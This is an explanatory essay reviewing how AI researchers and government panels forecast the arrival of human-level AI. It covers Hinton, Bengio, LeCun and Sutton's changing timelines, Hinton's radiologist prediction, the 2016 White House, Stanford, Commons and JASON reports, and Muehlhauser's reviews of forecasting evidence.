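Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, taught or influenced many leading machine learning researchers. His essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", posted in April 2018, begins with his wife's pregnancy fourteen years earlier. An ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that this raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. A test could show whether the baby had the condition, but it carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade before on a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the spots on the newer machine were noise. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

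The doctors in that story needed a system that tracked where its data came from and whether that data still applied, not a more intelligent machine. Jordan argued that people were building such systems for whole societies without an established discipline behind them, as builders had put up bridges before civil engineering existed. He thought that talk of an intelligence in silicon to rival our own "distracts us" from this work (quoted in Equitable Growth, *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*). In her response, *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence”*, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) agreed that many in the field had failed to separate basic understanding from engineering.

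Jordan forecast only that "we are very far from realizing human-imitative AI aspirations", a sentence that Digital Scholarship quotes from the version in *Harvard Data Science Review*. "Very far" is too vague to score. The lack of a theory of intelligence is weaker evidence for a long wait than it sounds, because engineers built useful steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and companies built language models without a theory of why they work so well. Jordan's complaint about engineering doesn't depend on the forecast, because systems that nobody can guarantee are a bigger problem if human-level AI is near.

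### Chollet on explosive growth

In November 2017, François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the popular deep learning library Keras, published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which attacked I. J. Good's idea of machines that improve themselves ever faster.

Chollet argued first that intelligence is always suited to a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Second, most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would achieve little. Third, self-improving systems already exist and do not improve explosively. Science, for example, produces instruments and knowledge that help further science, yet he thought its progress had been roughly steady even as the number of scientists grew exponentially. If the number of researchers doubles every twenty years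 and so does the work each discovery takes, the rate of discovery stays the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that December, pointing out that people do far better than chimpanzees in many environments that neither evolved for, so some minds must be more general than others. Chollet's second argument has also lost some force since then. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written down, so it begins with much of the culture that he thought an isolated machine would lack. His third argument is the strongest, because it gives a reason why improvements might become harder to find as fast as machines become better at finding them. Nobody has tested it directly, because people still lead the work of building each new system.

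Chollet expected human-level AI to improve gradually once it arrived, but that is not a forecast of when it will arrive. It could come in 2030 and improve gradually, or come in 2100 and improve greatly within days.

### The dates that Martin Ford collected

For *Architects of Intelligence*, published in November 2018, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Ng, Marcus, Brooks and Russell. He asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Only Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil let Ford print their names beside their dates. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks the latest, 2200.

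That average is nearly forty years later than the 2016 survey's 2061, but four answers of 2168 or later raise it. Without them the average is 2076. The median of all 18 is 2093, still well after 2061. Ford chose people for their prominence, but 18 are too few to show that prominent researchers expected a longer wait than their colleagues. Sixteen of the dates are anonymous, so it is not known whether Ng or Marcus gave a date, or what it was.

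## Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutton before 2020, and how they revised

Three of the people in Martin Ford's book, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had kept working on neural networks when few others in AI did, and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. None of them expected human-level AI soon. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio announced that they had changed their minds and described their earlier views. Their statements from the time confirm the direction of the change but not the exact numbers. LeCun also changed his dates, although he still rejects the method that persuaded the other two. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, had given earlier dates than the other three and had less to revise.

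In the table, only the last column contains recollections.

| Speaker | Date | What he expected at that time | What he recalled having expected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | About January 2015 | Human-level AI: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never | – |
| Hinton | May 2015 | AI "no sooner than 2070" | – |
| Hinton | 2018 | Two-hour Turing test: a reasonable chance in 10 to 100 years | – |
| Bengio | 2018 | No date, but not in the next few years | – |
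| LeCun | 2018 | AGI: perhaps 50 years, perhaps 100 | – |
| Hinton | March 2023 | General AI: perhaps 20 years or less | 20 to 50 years |
| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people: 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | 30 to 50 years, or longer |
| Bengio | Mid-2023 | Superhuman AI: 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence | Decades or even centuries |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI: several years if not a decade, possibly much longer | – |

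### Hinton's two forecasts of May 2015

Hinton made an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast, apparently in the same week. On 21 May 2015, The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported that he expected computers to have "common sense" within a decade. He thought people would chat with them for fun and might grow attached to them. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he then told Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070."

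The optimistic forecast rested on what Hinton called thought vectors. A program gives each word a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers during training until words with related meanings have similar lists. Subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris and adding those for Italy gives roughly the numbers for Rome. Hinton expected that programs could represent whole sentences the same way and then learn to reason with them. Modern language models represent text as lists of numbers, and by May 2025 hundreds of millions of people were talking to them. Hinton was largely right about conversation, though people still argue over how much common sense the models have.

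The two forecasts are compatible because Hinton expected computers to overtake people at different abilities at different times, as he told a University of Toronto interviewer in about 2016. He said that poetry, jokes and satire might take "a very long time" (Robinson, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*). He also predicted that within five years researchers could train a network with a trillion weights, up from about a billion. Google described one with 1.6 trillion in January 2021, though it used only a small part of them for each word. Hinton estimated that the brain has about a thousand trillion, but suggested that a trillion might be enough if the computer's learning rule was better than the brain's.

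By 2018 Hinton had replaced his 2070 estimate with a very wide range. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford asked him when a machine could converse as well as a person throughout a two-hour Turing test, rather than a five-minute one. Hinton saw a reasonable chance of this in 10 to 100 years, and a very small chance before the end of the next decade. The range, 2028 to 2118, is so wide that the
 small chance he gave for the next decade is the more useful forecast. Language models have since fooled judges in five-minute tests, but Ford's question deliberately excluded tests that short.

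Hinton expected reasoning to come late. He also rejected the idea of a single general-purpose machine and expected communities of systems that learn from one another. When Ford pointed out that Demis Hassabis was trying to build such a machine, Hinton answered that he and Hassabis had different predictions.

### Five years for radiologists

Hinton's most famous forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, he argued that people should stop training them. Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, then adding that it might be ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

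Sutton and Bengio were on stage with Hinton. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody objected, and The Decoder notes that Sutton nods in the video. Deep learning had just transformed image recognition, and reading a scan looked like another case of the same problem.

By 2021 programs had matched or beaten radiologists in studies of particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but none could do the whole job. Each typically looked for a few conditions on one kind of scan, while a radiologist must notice anything abnormal, relate it to the patient's history and advise other doctors. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* adds that some radiologists perform image-guided operations, which are much harder to automate.

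Demand for radiologists grew. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Mayo is only one employer, but Gans also describes radiologists as "thriving" almost ten years after the forecast. Hospitals still rely on them, and the ten-year version of the forecast expires in November 2026.

Hinton's advice was worse than his forecast. An American doctor who began the usual five-year residency in 2016 would have qualified in 2021. Even if machines had taken over in 2026, that doctor would have been useful for five years, so Hinton's ten-year hedge undermined his case for ending training at once. In 2024, a resident who had been in college when Hinton spoke looked back in The New Republic on the prediction that his job would be obsolete by then.

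In May 2025, Hinton acknowledged that he had been wrong to predict that AI would replace radiologists. He now says he spoke too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

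That explanation fits poorly with what he said in 2016, because better image analysis alone would not be a reason to stop training radiologists. But by 2018 he had drawn the distinction, telling Ford that networks would become much better than people at interpreting medical images but remain much worse at reasoning about them. He may remember this later, more careful view as the one he held on stage. In Ford's book, LeCun predicted that radiologists' jobs would change rather than disappear, which is closer to what happened.

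### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did (DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*). He then estimated, without much confidence, that they were 5 to 20 years away.

Language models were the main reason Hinton changed his mind. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dates the change to 2022, before which he had considered such systems inferior to people at language. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* emphasizes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 may have strengthened a view he had already begun to form. Hinton has also often mentioned PaLM, a Google model from April 2022 that could explain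 why a joke was funny. This part of his account is believable because he had said years earlier that jokes might take machines a very long time.

Hinton's second reason was that he had come to think these networks might learn in a better way than people do, since they held far more knowledge in far fewer connections. He had suggested this in 2016. He also argued that identical copies of a digital network can each study different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing their weights, which people can't do. He had told Ford in 2018 that nobody could give him their connection strengths, and that these would be useless to him anyway because his brain was wired differently. So he had most of the argument before 2020, but he had not yet seen a machine good enough to make him take it seriously.

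Hinton estimated a date by comparing the models of 2023 with those of five years earlier and imagining an equal step forward. The comparison is reasonable evidence that progress is fast, but it can't show how many more steps are needed. He had made a similar inference about radiology, where rapid progress on images was little evidence of progress on the rest of the job. The inference is somewhat safer for language models because they improved at many kinds of work at once.

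In August 2025 Hinton again gave a range of 5 to 20 years. This moved his dates from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, so he did not expect faster progress than he had in 2023.

### Bengio's refusal to give a date

Bengio, who led the Montreal research institute Mila, told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that it was "useless to guess a date" for human-level AI "because we have no clue," though he said it would not come in the next few years. He compared research to climbing a hill and finding more hills behind it, so nobody could count the breakthroughs still needed.

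Bengio said machines fell short because they could not learn causes by acting on the world and watching the effects, and because they relied on people to label their examples. He also doubted that a computer could get the full meaning of words from text alone, without linking them to images or objects. Language models trained on text went much further than this would suggest. Bengio had pioneered networks that predict the next word, so he was well placed to foresee this, but he had reason to distrust his own foresight. In 2014 his group's program learned to write captions for photographs, and he told Ford that a year earlier he would have thought this impossible so soon. That October, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that describing an image would need at least twenty more years of basic research. The New Yorker reported that Google announced a captioning program the next month.

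Bengio called scenarios in which a superintelligent machine keeps improving itself "science fiction", although he allowed that things might be different in a few decades. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That June he wrote that he was 95% confident that superhuman AI would take between 5 and 20 years. He explained that machines had learned to converse much sooner than he expected, and that a digital system that matched people could soon surpass them, partly because its copies can share what they learn.

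This is a very narrow range for someone who had called all dates useless five years earlier. ChatGPT was good evidence that one large obstacle was gone, which justified moving some probability to earlier years, but it did not show that no others remained. Carl Shulman's objection to Shane Legg's 2009 forecast applies here too, since well-informed colleagues such as LeCun disagreed.

Bengio has since worked mainly on safety. He founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report. The report's second edition, published in February 2026, leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or speed up. Dozens of experts wrote it, so it is not his personal forecast.

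### Why language models did not persuade LeCun

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave the most detailed list of what AI still lacked. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he argued that babies learn most of what they know by watching. They learn that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported things fall, long before anyone can explain it to them. From this they build what researchers call a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what would happen if they acted differently. They can then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions.

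For example, he said, a person learns to drive in about 15 hours without crashing because they can foresee that turning the wheel near a cliff would be a bad idea. A program that learned only by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times. He thought it would probably take ten years to find a way for machines to learn world models by observation and put it to use. Other obstacles might then appear, so AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years".

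Hinton accepted much of this in 2018. He too thought that a child learns by predicting what comes next, and he told Ford that a network trained to predict the next word does something similar without human labels. He and LeCun disagree about whether predicting text is enough. LeCun had told Ford that language was only a by-product of intelligence. Orangutans, he said, are almost as clever as people and have excellent models of the world, but they have no language. He therefore wasn't looking for a machine that talks well as evidence of human-level AI, whereas Hinton had agreed to discuss AGI in terms of a machine's ability to hold a long conversation.

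In April 2023, while Hinton was changing his mind in public, LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against the proposed pause. LeCun touched on why he thought language models would not grow into AGI (*Ng and LeCun on the 6 month pause*). One argument he used that year was mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

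(1 − e)ⁿ.

Under LeCun's formula, with an error rate of 0.1% per token (e = 0.1%), a 1,000-token answer stays correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. Models can often detect and correct mistakes, as Google's LEAP system did on the Putnam problems with the help of a proof checker. The formula therefore fits a model that must answer in one pass much better than one that can revise.

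His prediction that there would be no "significant progress" until machines learned the way babies do also looks wrong, because language models learned much everyday physical knowledge from text. It holds up better for robots, which still learn physical skills far less efficiently than people. Since 2018, AI has improved much less at what a cat or an orangutan can do than at conversation or mathematics.

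In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and perhaps much longer, which is far sooner than the 50 or 100 years he had suggested to Ford. He apparently became more hopeful about the alternatives to language models. He prefers to avoid the term AGI, and has said that "there is no such thing as AGI" because he regards human intelligence as specialised too (OODA Loop). At the end of 2025 he left Meta, as Facebook is now called, to found a company that builds world models. In September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy, he still did not regard language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence. His new company depends on this view being right, but he already held much the same view in 2018.

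### Sutton's early dates and his doubts about language models

In *Creating Human-level AI*, slides apparently prepared for the January 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He gave a 10% chance that it would never arrive, mainly because people might destroy themselves first. His 50% date was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' in the 2012–13 survey, but the same as the general AI enthusiasts'.

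Sutton based his optimism partly on a chart in which the computing power that $1,000 can buy doubles every 18 months. That would multiply it by about 1,000 between 2015 and 2030, and by about 100,000 by 2040. He did not say how much computing power human-level AI would need, and called his probabilities an educated guess. He also argued from the history of chess, Go, language processing and image recognition, where researchers had thought that human ideas were the key, but general methods with more computing power or data had won each time. He later developed this argument into his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

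On one of his slides, Sutton extrapolated the improvement of Go programs to a computer world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, nine years earlier. Like Rémi Coulom, Sutton had put the date too late, even though he expected methods that rely on computing power to succeed.

Sutton's dates can't be scored yet. If his 25% probability of human-level AI by 2030 is spread evenly over the years from 2015, about 20 percentage points fell before October 2026. Someone who had kept his 2015 forecast, and learned only that human-level AI hadn't arrived by then, would now put the 50% date after 2040.

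Sutton remained optimistic. In the abstract for a February 2016 talk at the University of British Columbia, he called artificial superintelligence "not imminent" but thought it might well arrive within his listeners' lifetimes. In 2022 he told an audience in Alberta that understanding intelligence "may soon be within reach" (Amii, *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*, 2022).

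Sutton does not regard language models as the best confirmation of his lesson, though many people do because the models improved so much with more data and computing power. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to imitate what people say, has no goal in the world, and does not keep learning from the results of its own actions. He therefore expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, much as AlphaGo Zero overtook programs that had studied human games. LeCun shares his low opinion of language models but disagrees about what should replace them, and told Ford that pure trial and error was hopelessly inefficient outside games. Companies have meanwhile begun to train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. These models do more than imitate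 text, so they do not fit Sutton's description.

### How well the men remembered

Hinton correctly recalls that he used to expect a longer wait for general AI, but his accounts of how long vary. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected it in 20 to 50 years. Five weeks later he gave the figure as 30 to 50 years or longer. The New Yorker's 2023 profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* says he had thought his work might bear fruit a century later. None of these is the same as his 2015 forecast of "no sooner than 2070", which meant a wait of at least 55 years. If anything, his best-known recollection makes his change of mind look smaller than it was.

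The older statements also have weaknesses as evidence. Hinton gave the 2070 date in a conversation between scientists at the end of a conference, with a reporter listening, and he may not have weighed it carefully. The interviews in Ford's book are a more reliable guide to what each man was willing to endorse, because Ford let them correct and expand the text before publication. But Ford asked Hinton about a long Turing test, which an expert could expect a machine to pass well before machines could do everything else people do.

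Bengio's recollection is harder to match with what he said at the time. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. But in 2018 he had declined to give any estimate, saying "we have no clue", which is compatible with ten years as well as two hundred. He may have privately expected a long wait, but his 2018 answer did not forecast one.

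## The government and academic panels of 2016

Between September 2016 and January 2017, four panels in the United States and Britain published reports on AI for governments and the public. Three said general AI was not close, and the fourth left the question open. None worked out its own forecast, so the reports add little to the surveys and expert opinions they relied on. They matter mainly because officials used them to decide how much attention to give the subject.

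The first report was Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). On 12 October, the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). JASON, a group of independent scientists, wrote the last report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, for the US Department of Defense.

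| Panel | Members | Task | Material it drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 17 experts, mostly AI researchers | Effects of AI on a typical North American city by 2030 | The members' own knowledge |
| White House | Officials from federal agencies | State of AI, and what government should do about it | Five public workshops, 161 written responses, earlier panels, one expert survey |
| House of Commons | Members of Parliament | Jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues | 67 written submissions, 12 witnesses, a visit to DeepMind |
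| JASON | Independent scientists | AI research relevant to defence | Unclassified briefings, largely from academics |

### Stanford's view to 2030

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began at Stanford in 2014, appoints a new panel every five years. Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the first panel. Its members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who both publicly doubted that general AI was near.

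The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. It did not define "near future", but its study looked ahead only to 2030, so readers could reasonably take the judgment to cover about fourteen years. The members gave no probability and did not survey their colleagues.

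The panel's milestone also differed from human-level AI, because a machine could do all the intellectual work people do without having goals of its own. Companies now sell programs that work for hours towards a goal set by a user, so the panel's prediction has held only if such goals do not count.

The same experts thought it was "not too soon for social debate" about sharing the wealth from AI, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*.

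### "At least decades" from the White House

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, defined general AI as a system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It reported that private-sector experts agreed such a system "will not be achieved for at least decades", and that its own technology committee concurred. In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by October 2036.

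The consensus had exceptions, and a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. It also cites Herbert Simon's forecast for chess and the hopes for machine translation, both of which were premature. The council's other reason was that every narrow application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to build general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway.

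The only survey figures in the report come from Müller and Bostrom. The council summarised them as showing that half the respondents thought human-level general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. It called such predictions highly uncertain, but they don't support "very unlikely" by 2036. The respondents as a whole had given a 10% chance by 2022 and 50% by 2040. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches

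10% + 40% × (14/18) ≈ 41%

by 2036. The same calculation gives about 28% for the most-cited authors, whose dates were 2024 and 2050.

The survey's milestone, most professions, may have been easier than the council's. But Grace and colleagues asked about every task in their 2016 survey, which was not yet published, and the forecasts they collected, a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2061, imply about 22% by 2036. Only that survey's forecast for the full automation of labor, a 10% chance by 2036, comes close to the council's "very unlikely".

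Another footnote gives reasons to distrust long-range forecasts. A review of fifty years of technology forecasts found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. A second review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which, by the council's account, put general AI within the next 20 years. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that general AI is close, but the finding about coin flips applies equally to confident claims that it will not arrive within 20 years.

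### Signs that general AI might be approaching

The White House report's most useful contribution on timing may be its list of warning signs. Officials asked researchers at the workshops how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer, and the National Science and Technology Council sorted their answers into three kinds.

| Warning sign | Example given in 2016 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
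| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Not for housework; language models do it for many kinds of office work |
| One method replaces several | A single method for applications that had each needed their own | Largely happened: similar networks now handle text, images and sound |
| Researchers solve a specific technical problem, such as carrying learning over to new tasks | A system trained on English–Spanish translation quickly learns Chinese–French, or to write Russian poetry | Happened with large language models |

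The researchers mentioned transfer learning, the ability to carry learning over to new tasks, more often than any other specific technical problem. By their own criteria, general AI has come a good deal closer since 2016, though none of them claimed that these criteria would show how far away it still was.

The council recommended that its AI subcommittee track such milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and that companies warn the government when they expected to reach one. The administration that was to receive the reports left office three months later. The council also foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing competition as one of its reasons.

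### Why early arrival was to have little effect on policy

Based on its view of how far off general AI was, the council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not those fears were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative risks, it said, was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

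This argument depends more than it seems to on general AI being far off. If it is thirty years away, officials can practise on present problems and change course later. If it is ten years away, the right policies are different, because officials have to start at once on anything that takes a decade to set up, such as an international agreement with inspectors.

The usual objection is that even a small chance of human-level AI arriving early can justify preparing for it. The computer scientist David McAllester had made this point before the report appeared, in a blog post quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He recalled that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used to answer "between five and five hundred years" when asked for a date. McAllester thought nobody could predict it, so he considered it prudent to think about how to make such machines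 friendly.

Officials who see a 10% chance of general AI within 20 years will probably lose nothing by waiting until experts agree that it is near, but if it does arrive in that time, they may have started preparing too late. Whether to take that risk depends on how bad the outcome would be, which can't be judged from the most likely arrival date. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and made its risks a priority. Someone who considers a 10% chance "very unlikely" could agree with both this estimate and the White House's, so the disagreement was at least partly about how to act on a 10% chance.

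The council did accept some of this reasoning. It considered some attention to harmful superintelligence prudent and recommended funding long-term research. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, which had sent its own submission, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Etzioni also welcomed the report, writing in a reply published with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) that it had partly eased his concern about the media misrepresenting Bostrom's work.

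In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order aimed specifically at very capable systems, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their purpose. Ordinary privacy and product safety rules do not include such a requirement. At least in the view of the officials who wrote the order, then, the claim that the same policies would serve in either case had stopped being true within seven years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

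### Obama's interview with Wired

In an interview that Wired published the same month as the White House report, Obama said his top science advisers had given him the impression that "we're still a reasonably long way away" from computers smarter than people. Holdren was one of those advisers, so this probably repeats the report's judgment rather than independently supporting it. Obama told his national security team to worry more, for now, about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems than about machines taking over the world.

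Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, said in the conversation that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs. Those ten years have now passed, and there is no general agreement that such a system exists.

### The House of Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March 2016, after the British government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee did not ask the public when general AI would arrive. In its report, it noted only a "continuing debate about when such general artificial intelligence might be achieved", and about whether it is possible at all. It also quoted the 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines could be humanity's worst mistake.

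The MPs heard from people who had views on when general AI might arrive. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute gave evidence in May, and three committee members met Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman at DeepMind in June. But the published note of that visit covers AlphaGo, hospital software, ethics and safety, and includes no date for general AI.

The committee thought some of the larger effects of AI "might still be decades away", but driverless cars and computers that help diagnose cancer had already arrived. It thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field but wanted careful scrutiny to begin immediately. The acting chair, Tania Mathias, said in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in Star Wars.

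The MPs observed that people can rarely predict how a technology will develop, so policymakers tend to examine it too late to have much influence. This case for starting early did not depend on a date. They proposed a permanent commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The following year it set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as an advisory body within government rather than at the institute.

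### JASON's report for the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense asked JASON about AI research, including AGI. JASON described AGI as a small field of researchers hoping to build machines that can do any task a person might do, and said its fame was out of proportion to its size and success. It advised the department to spend only modestly on AGI and more on AI that helps people do their jobs. IT Pro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON's main finding, that amid a revolution in AI there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

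That sentence describes the state of research at the time and is not a forecast, though the press treated it as one. IT Pro's headline said the scientists had ruled out a threat, as did Motherboard's, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. In the passages Motherboard quoted, the scientists made the narrower claim that fears like Elon Musk's did not match the research directions advancing fastest. In Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), Steven Aftergood wrote that sentient machines were "far over the horizon", but that phrase was his own.

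JASON also argued that existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" towards AGI, because they follow complicated rules and do not set goals for themselves. This was a fair point about drones and missiles, but it was weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive, because few people expected AGI to develop from weapons.

JASON's more serious mistake was treating AGI as a field separate from the rest of AI. The most general systems of the following decade came from ordinary deep learning, which JASON had identified as one of the fastest-moving areas, and had little to do with the small community that called its work AGI. The White House report contains a similar mistake. Predicting the next word of a text looked like another narrow task in 2016, but companies extended it to build systems with very broad abilities. Whether those systems can reach human level is still disputed,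 but the split between narrow and general AI had made this route to broad abilities hard to see. JASON's first recommendation, to have knowledgeable staff track the fastest-moving areas, was therefore better preparation for general AI than anything it wrote about AGI.

### Later reports

US officials kept repeating the 2016 judgment and somewhat strengthened it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a report for members of Congress, that "experts generally agree that it will be many decades" before general AI. The report appeared in November 2019, just after Zhang and colleagues had surveyed most of their respondents, who together gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2034 and a 50% chance by 2060. "Many decades" is a reasonable summary of the 2060 date, but members of Congress could not have inferred the 10% chance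 by 2034 from it.

Stanford's second panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, reported in September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3. The study's standing committee had asked it about the prospects for more general AI. The panel answered that fully general systems were still far off, but that researchers had made important progress on abilities such systems would need, including learning without labelled examples and transfer learning, which means applying knowledge from one task to another. Transfer learning was the technical problem that researchers had mentioned most often to the White House.

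The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest current counterpart to the White House report. Some thirty governments, along with international organisations, nominated its advisers. Its February 2026 edition gives no date for general AI and leaves open how fast AI will progress up to 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The White House saw no such dilemma in 2016 because it expected to need the same policies either way. It forecast that general AI was very unlikely before October 2036, which is still ten years away.

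## Timeline reasoning among AI safety researchers and effective altruists, 2014 to 2019

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers can do the most good. Effective altruists worked closely with the small group of AI safety researchers, and both groups paid more attention to advanced AI after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Like the White House officials of 2016, they thought nobody could forecast well when human-level AI would arrive. But they drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to prepare for an early arrival, because the wide range of possible dates included some early ones.

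### Muehlhauser's reviews of the evidence

Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, before moving to Open Philanthropy. In his 2015 review, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, he concluded that people knew "very little" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. He first made Müller and Bostrom's definition of it stricter. The machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training. It could cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, so the definition concerned what was possible rather than what employers would buy.

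Muehlhauser put some trust in only one survey group, the most-cited authors polled in 2012–13, and even they disagreed widely. The median date by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation was 110 years. He also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems rash without a clear path to the technology and a later one seems overconfident. On a chart of published forecasts, the median predicted date had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

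The other common method was to estimate how much computation the brain does and find the year when a computer of that power becomes affordable. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, so by one calculation such a computer already cost about $3 an hour, while by another it might not be affordable until as late as 2087. Having enough computing power also wasn't sufficient to reproduce a brain's abilities. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for years, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. The hardware extrapolations roughly agreed with the surveys, but Muehlhauser thought this might be because researchers had read the extrapolations before answering.

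When he argued with other forecasters, he sometimes changed their minds about part of their reasoning, such as how much to learn from past mistakes, but their dates rarely moved. Their dates apparently did not come from the reasons they gave, and he admitted that the same might be true of his own. His 70% interval was about 10 to 120 years, or 2025 to 2135, and he warned that on another day he might have said 15 to 90. He was confident only that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years, and he was right, since no machine met his definition in October 2025.

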